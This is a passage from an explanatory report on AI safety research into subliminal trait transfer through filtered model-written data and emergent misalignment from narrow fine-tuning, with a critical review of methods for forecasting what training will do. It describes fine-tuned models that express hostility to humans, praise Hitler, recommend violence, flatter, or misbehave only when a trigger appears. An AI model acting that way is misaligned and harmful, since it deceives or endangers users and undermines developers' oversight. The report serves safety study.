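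They also tried distillation with a richer signal. The student writes ordinary text, and at each position it trains to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the student picked up more of the preference from the other model's teacher than from a teacher made from its own starting model. The text never mentions bears, but the training signal includes the teacher's raised probability for "bear", which the student can copy directly. In a variant that used only the teacher's most probable tokens, removing animal names from the signal eliminated almost all the transfer from the Pythia model with 160 million weights to the one with 410 million. So this experiment is weaker evidence than the number experiment that unrelated data can carry a trait between different models.

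Hadley and Gultepe argue that the teacher and student must start from the same model. They reasoned that adding random noise to a model's weights should weaken the effect if meaningful associations carry the trait, because the noise would obscure them, but strengthen it if the trait is carried by accidental links, like the one between owls and 87 in the toy model. They added noise to two models and used each noisy model as both teacher and student. The change in preference grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion weights, and 1.3 in Llama.

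This is fairly good evidence that accidental links matter. The claim that teacher and student must share a starting model is an inference, because every teacher and student in the study began from the same weights. A direct test would give them different noise, a variant the researchers mention but did not try. Their theory also does not rule out the small transfers that Tang and colleagues measured. Models that learn from similar text may come to share some of these links by chance or for reasons nobody has identified.

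Traits can pass between different models more easily through richer data than through numbers. Draganov and colleagues (2026) passed preferences between model families through filtered ordinary text, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) attributes this to the breadth of subjects in the data. Evans told 80,000 Hours about a similar case at Google DeepMind. One Gemini model's habit of denying that the year was 2026 passed to another, although researchers had filtered out examples of it. Since the two models had separate training runs, he thinks the data probably contained subtle associations that the filter missed. If he is right, a better filter might have caught them, but no filter that looks for meaning would catch an accidental link.

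It seems settled that a model can pass a preference to a student through numbers when both have the same starting model, and that the effect is usually much weaker, but not always zero, when their starting models differ. Whether numbers can carry a harmful trait between large models from different companies is still open.

### Naming the starting model

In the basic comparison, E[f(A(S′))] − E[f(A(S))], the starting model is part of the training procedure A, so changing it can change the result even when S and S′ stay the same. A claim such as "these number sequences make a model prefer owls" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the starting model, as well as the behavior measured and the replacement data.

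Suppose an old version of the cooking company's assistant, which had learned bad advice from the forum, writes answers to 10,000 cooking questions. The company wants to fine-tune the old assistant's starting model on these answers. As a precaution, it deletes every answer about storing food. Suppose the new assistant gives unsafe answers 12% of the time if it trains on all the data and 10% if it trains on the filtered data. The company concludes that the old assistant's answers contribute two points and that pretraining causes the rest.

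A third run shows the mistake. The company has the starting model, which never trained on the forum pairs, answer the remaining questions, and fine-tunes on those answers instead. The rate falls from 10% to 5%, so half of what remained after filtering came through answers that don't mention food storage. The filter removed the examples that looked like the cause, but the rate also depended on which model wrote the other answers. Those five points might disappear if the company used the old assistant's answers to train another company's model.

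The same doubt applies to the goblin case. OpenAI filtered out training data that contained creature words, but if models with the goblin habit wrote some of the remaining data, the filter may have missed part of the cause. In its account, OpenAI does not report testing this. The doubt is much weaker for O'Brien and colleagues' filtering of data on dangerous biology, because people wrote most of the remaining text and these accidental links exist only in text written by a model.

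A good result with one student also doesn't prove that a filtered dataset is safe. Evans warns that a different student, or a different mixture of data, might bring out the unwanted trait. Tang and colleagues saw this with versions of Pythia from different points in pretraining. Numbers from teachers based on the version at step 85,000 affected that version less than they affected later ones. A developer who tested the numbers only on the earlier version would have underestimated their effect on the finished model.

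## Attempts to forecast what training will do

Before announcing emergent misalignment in February 2025, Betley and colleagues surveyed other researchers to find out whether they would have expected it. According to the team's description, quoted in Boing Boing (2025), respondents read a long list of possible experimental results, which mixed the real results with other plausible ones, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

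Mixing the results was a sensible precaution, because people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The peer review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* contains a possible example. One referee called it very surprising that training a model on insecure code led it to express hatred of humans. Another referee at first called the observation original, but in the next round argued that it was unsurprising because researchers had shown in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal. A forecast based on that explanation would have been wrong, since the fine-tuned model still refused nearly all harmful requests.

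The survey is weak evidence about how well researchers can forecast. Owain Evans called it "a little survey" to 80,000 Hours, and neither he nor the announcement gave the number of respondents or how the team chose them. If ten randomly chosen researchers had answered and all had been surprised, up to 26% of all researchers could still have expected the result, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26). The survey also measured surprise rather than probability. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance of some misbehavior outside coding could still call praise for Hitler very surprising, because a specific outcome is less likely than the general one that includes it.

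The survey was also about an experiment whose result the team had already found odd. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues took the responses as a sign of "an alarming gap" in the understanding of alignment. They may be right, but a survey about one striking result can't show how often forecasts fail, because researchers also run many fine-tuning experiments with dull results. A better test would be to collect probability forecasts for a random sample of planned experiments, run the experiments, and score the forecasts.

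### Did a theory predict it?

Some proponents of simulator theory, which the pseudonymous writer Janus set out in 2022, think the results should have surprised nobody. According to this theory, a base model learns from its training text to continue the writing of many kinds of people. Post-training then makes one character, a helpful assistant, much more likely than the others. Fine-tuning on insecure code shifts the odds toward characters who would write such code.

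An invented example shows how this could produce broad malice. Suppose the character writing the code could be an incompetent programmer, a malicious one, or a saboteur who is kind in everything except code, with odds of 100 to 10 to 1 before fine-tuning. The incompetent programmer leaves a security hole in 60% of programs, and the other two do so in 90%. Each insecure program therefore multiplies the odds of the malicious programmer against the incompetent one by 1.5. After 20 insecure programs, the malicious programmer is about 330 times as likely as the incompetent one and still ten times as likely as the kind saboteur, so the assistant should become malicious in general.

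But if the incompetent programmer also leaves a hole in 90% of programs, the odds stay at 100 to 10 to 1, and the assistant should become clumsy rather than hostile. These numbers don't come from the theory, so it is compatible with both outcomes, and only the experiment showed which to expect.

Advocates of the theory can point to one relevant warning from more than a year before the experiment. The warning was that reinforcement learning would reward flattery and deceit, because models had already learned both from human text and the people scoring the answers would sometimes be fooled. This was a real forecast, and GPT-4o's flattering update fits it well. It did not cover the finding that a few thousand coding examples would make a chat model recommend violence. The theory's advocates could have run that experiment earlier but did not. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, *Training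 large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behavior.

Evans made a more specific forecast in a 2025 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. The host, Daniel Filan, suggested that mixing the insecure code with normal answers might keep the misbehavior from spreading. Evans replied that the model might then be misaligned on coding tasks and aligned otherwise, and that tests in ordinary language might miss the problem. His team had done few experiments of that kind, and he was reasoning from an earlier one in which a model misbehaved only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The following year, Dubiński and colleagues reported the pattern Evans had described as conditional misalignment. His forecast gave no rates, but a developer could have used it to choose which prompts to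 test.

### Why testing the starting model is not enough

A developer might hope to forecast the effect of training by testing the starting model thoroughly. A very small example shows why this can fail. Take two models that each turn a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂, into one output:

Model A: f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Model B: f = s × (x₁ + x₂)

All the parameters (w₁, w₂ and s) start at zero, so both models give 0 for every input and no test of their behavior can distinguish them. Training then reduces each model's squared error, ½(f − 1)², on a single example, x = (1, 0) with the correct answer y = 1.

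In model A, the gradient for w₁ is w₁ − 1, and the gradient for w₂ is zero because w₂ is multiplied by an input of 0. Training therefore raises w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at 0. In model B, the gradient for s is s − 1, so training raises s to 1. Both models now answer the training example correctly, but at the new input (0, 1), model A gives 0 and model B gives 1.

If (1, 0) stands for a coding question, (0, 1) for any other question and f for the tendency to misbehave, then model A has learned to misbehave only on coding questions and model B on all questions. Both models behaved the same before training, were trained on the same data and behaved the same on that data afterwards.

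Someone who could look inside the models would have known what to expect. After one small training step on input x, the output at another input x′ changes by

step size × (y − f(x)) × (J(x) · J(x′))

where J(x) is the list of slopes from the previous section. For model A, J is (1, 0) at the first input and (0, 1) at the second, so the product is 0. For model B, J is 1 at both, so the product is 1. With a step size of 0.1, the formula forecasts no change in model A's output at (0, 1) and a rise of 0.1 in model B's.

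Clean test results therefore do not guarantee a correct forecast of how a real model will respond to training. Two assistants can pass the same tests and respond differently to the same fine-tuning data, and more tests of the same kind may not reveal the difference. A developer could also put the training examples in the starting model's prompt and look for changes in its answers. This would have given the wrong forecast for insecure code, because the misalignment did not appear when the examples were in the prompt instead of the training data, according to a referee's summary in the peer review file.

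Behavior before training can still be useful evidence. In the example, the models' outputs reveal nothing about their structure because every parameter is zero. If the parameters started at random values, model B would still give equal outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), while model A almost certainly would not, so one test would distinguish them. A real starting model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text, and its answers reflect what it learned.

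Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, provide some evidence that a pretrained model's answers can help predict its behavior after further training. They scored the harmlessness of a pretrained model's answers to each test question, and of the answers from versions that had gone through post-training and narrow fine-tuning on bad data. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.30, both on 1,414 general questions and on 320 questions about harmful behavior. A correlation of 0.30 explains about 9% of the variance between questions, a small but real amount.

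### Forecasts from the data's average activation

Betley and colleagues left open how to predict emergent misalignment systematically. Several teams have since tried to do so from the starting model's activations.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, call their forecasting task Data2Behavior. They run the starting model on each training example, record the activations at the last token, and average them over the dataset. Then, without training the model on the data, they ask it test questions while adding this average, multiplied by a scaling factor α, to its activations. They hope this pushes the model in the same direction that training on the data would have.

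The researchers tested the method on data that increase a model's preference for something the data never visibly mention, as in subliminal learning. The table gives the percentage of answers in which Qwen3-14B (14 billion weights) named the target when asked for its favorite animal, leader or place.

| Target | Starting model | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
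| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| New York | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecast got the direction right for three of the four targets and came close to the right size for two. But it predicted a rise of 7 to 13 points for every target, while the actual changes ranged from a fall of 72 points to a rise of 89. Its average error was 40.5 points, compared with 46 for a forecast of no change.

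Even these figures overstate how well the method forecasts, because Wang and colleagues tried scaling factors from 0 to 8 and reported the best result as the prediction. A developer who has not yet trained the model cannot know which factor is best. With 128 examples of the Reagan data, the forecast was 18.2% at a factor of 1, 20.0% at 2 and 11.6% at 3. At factors of 3 or more, the model tends to produce repetitive nonsense. A fair test would choose the factor using some datasets and then forecast the results for others.

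The New York result also depends on which model is the baseline. Fine-tuning on ordinary data, without the hidden preference, lowered the model's preference for New York to 0.8%. The New York data lowered the preference by 72.4 points from the starting model, but left it 2.6 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning did. The method predicted the right direction for the second comparison but was badly wrong about the first, which is the change a user of the finished model would notice.

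Wang and colleagues also forecast how often the model would comply with unsafe requests after fine-tuning on code. The starting model did so 40.75% of the time. The forecasts were 44.85% for insecure code and 45.05% for secure code, and the actual rates were 45.40% and 47.85%. The forecasts were close, but secure code raised the rate slightly more than insecure code did, so this test did not reproduce the contrast that defines emergent misalignment.

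All the examples in the preference datasets came from a model with the preference, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that mixed data would be harder. If only 3% of the examples carry a trait, as in one version of the Hitler experiment, averaging dilutes their contribution by a factor of about 33. The method also adds the same numbers to the activations whatever the question, so it is poorly suited to forecasting behavior that appears only after a trigger.

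### Forecasts from directions and distances

Another approach starts from a trait instead of a dataset. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the "persona vectors" of Chen and colleagues (2025), which are directions in a model's activations that represent traits. The vector for evil, for example, is the difference between a model's activations after a system prompt that asks for evil behavior and its activations after one that asks for kindness. Chen and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning shifts models along such directions.

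A developer could forecast the effect of training on a dataset by measuring how far the dataset's answers point along a persona vector, compared with the model's own answers to the same requests. Because this method takes the answers into account, it could in principle tell insecure code from secure code. But someone has to think of the trait first, and a vector for evil would not help forecast that training on old bird names makes a model answer as if it were the 19th century.

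A single direction may also not work for all kinds of bad data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight version of Olmo on several datasets and extracted a misalignment direction from each resulting model. The directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were nearly unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. This is only indirect evidence against forecasting with persona vectors, because those come from prompts and these directions come from fine-tuned models.

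Li and colleagues propose a different forecast, based on how close each test prompt is to the training prompts. They run the starting model on the training prompts and average its activations at the last token of each. They then measure how far the model's activations on each test prompt are from that average. They predict that the closest prompts will bring out the most malice after fine-tuning.

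They tested this on 822 prompts from real conversations with chatbots, using 12 combinations of six models and four datasets of bad code or bad advice. After each model was fine-tuned, another language model scored the malice of each of its answers from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the prompts by distance, put them in groups of up to 20, and compared each group's distance with its average malice. The rank correlation averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

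Grouping makes the relationship look stronger than it is for single prompts, because averaging 20 answers removes most of the noise. If malice falls steadily with distance, a correlation of about −0.23 across single prompts would become −0.73 after grouping. The researchers also report each model's result at the layer where the correlation was strongest, though the pattern held across many layers.

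The bigger limitation is that the method forecasts where misalignment will appear but not whether it will. It uses only the training prompts, which are the same in the original experiment's secure and insecure datasets. It would therefore make identical forecasts for both, although only the insecure one makes the model malicious.

Li and colleagues used the idea to choose a further experiment. The advice datasets had seemed to produce more misalignment than insecure code, and their prompts looked more like the test questions. So the researchers rewrote bad medical advice as code, keeping the content the same, and rewrote insecure code as advice. Across the models and datasets, the code versions were about half as effective at producing misalignment as the advice versions. This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the format deliberately.

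Zhang and colleagues also used activations from before narrow fine-tuning. They summarized each test prompt's activations with 150 numbers and fitted a regression to predict the prompt's harmlessness score after fine-tuning. It explained 20 to 50% of the variation between prompts left out of the fit. This shows that the starting model's activations contain useful information, but a developer could not have used this regression to make a forecast before training, because fitting it required scores from models that had already been fine-tuned. It would work on a new dataset only if the same relationship held there, and Zhang and colleagues found that different datasets produced different patterns of scores across the questions.

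### Trying the training on a small scale

The simplest forecast is a trial run. The developer fine-tunes the same starting model on the data, or a sample of it, and tests the result before committing to the full run. This requires no theory of how models generalize.

Running the training often takes little compute. Wang and colleagues' method took about 7.5 minutes on one GPU to forecast the panda preference, while the fine-tuning itself took 42 minutes. The difference matters to someone screening many datasets, since for 1,000 datasets of this size the forecasts would take about 125 GPU-hours and the training about 700. A developer with one dataset would do better to train on it, because the forecasts for Reagan and New York were off by more than 75 points.

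A trial on a smaller model is less reliable. A company that had tested the insecure code only on GPT-4o-mini would have judged it safe for GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues use "emergent" for abilities that nobody could predict by extrapolating from weaker models. They report more misalignment in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4.1-mini, and more in Qwen3 with 32 billion weights than with 8 billion. If this pattern holds, misalignment in a small model is a serious warning about the large one, but its absence means little. Some other data are easier to test on small models, since training on bad medical advice misaligned even a model with half a billion weights. Small models may be the only affordable way to test pretraining data, but such tests have the problems described in the section on retraining ablations.

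The trial also has to run long enough. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment generally grew as the error on the training data fell, and changing the schedule of step sizes did not produce a model that learned the data equally well with much less misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein's models typically learned nearly all of the insecure coding skill before they showed any misalignment, so a trial that stopped when a model had learned 80% of the skill would have missed the misalignment. However, Evans told Filan that repeating the 6,000 examples several times barely changed the rate of misalignment, though his team had tried this only once. He thinks the rate levels off because a model that already writes insecure code nearly every time has little left to learn from the data. A reasonable rule is to continue the trial until its training error is about as low as the developer expects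 in the full run.

A single trial run can mislead by chance. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues averaged over ten runs on the insecure code and six on each control. If a behavior appears in one run out of three, three trial runs have a 30% chance of missing it, and ten have a 2% chance. A trial also needs control runs. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website, using either the answers readers had rated highest or those rated lowest. Both sets made the models broadly misaligned, but the low-rated answers had a stronger effect. A developer who tried only the low-rated answers might have attributed the whole effect to their poor quality.

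A trial is a poor forecast if the full run uses the data at a different stage of training. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, documents about badly behaved AI had opposite effects on the finished model depending on when the researchers added them. Fine-tuning a finished model on such documents is more like adding them at the end of pretraining, so it could easily mispredict the effect of adding them throughout. Later training can also change the result, as post-training did in those experiments, so a trial of fine-tuning data should include any training that will follow.

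The developer still has to choose the right prompts for testing the trial model, and a forecast from activations can help. In the earlier example, one user prompt in 1,000 resembled the bad training data, the model answered a quarter of those maliciously, and a test with random prompts would probably miss them. If the developer instead ranked a million logged prompts by how close their activations were to those of the training prompts, and the 1,000 similar ones came out on top, testing the first 20 would turn up about five malicious answers. Real rankings are much less accurate, but the developer can compute the distances with only the starting model and the prompts, so they can choose the test prompts before the trial begins.
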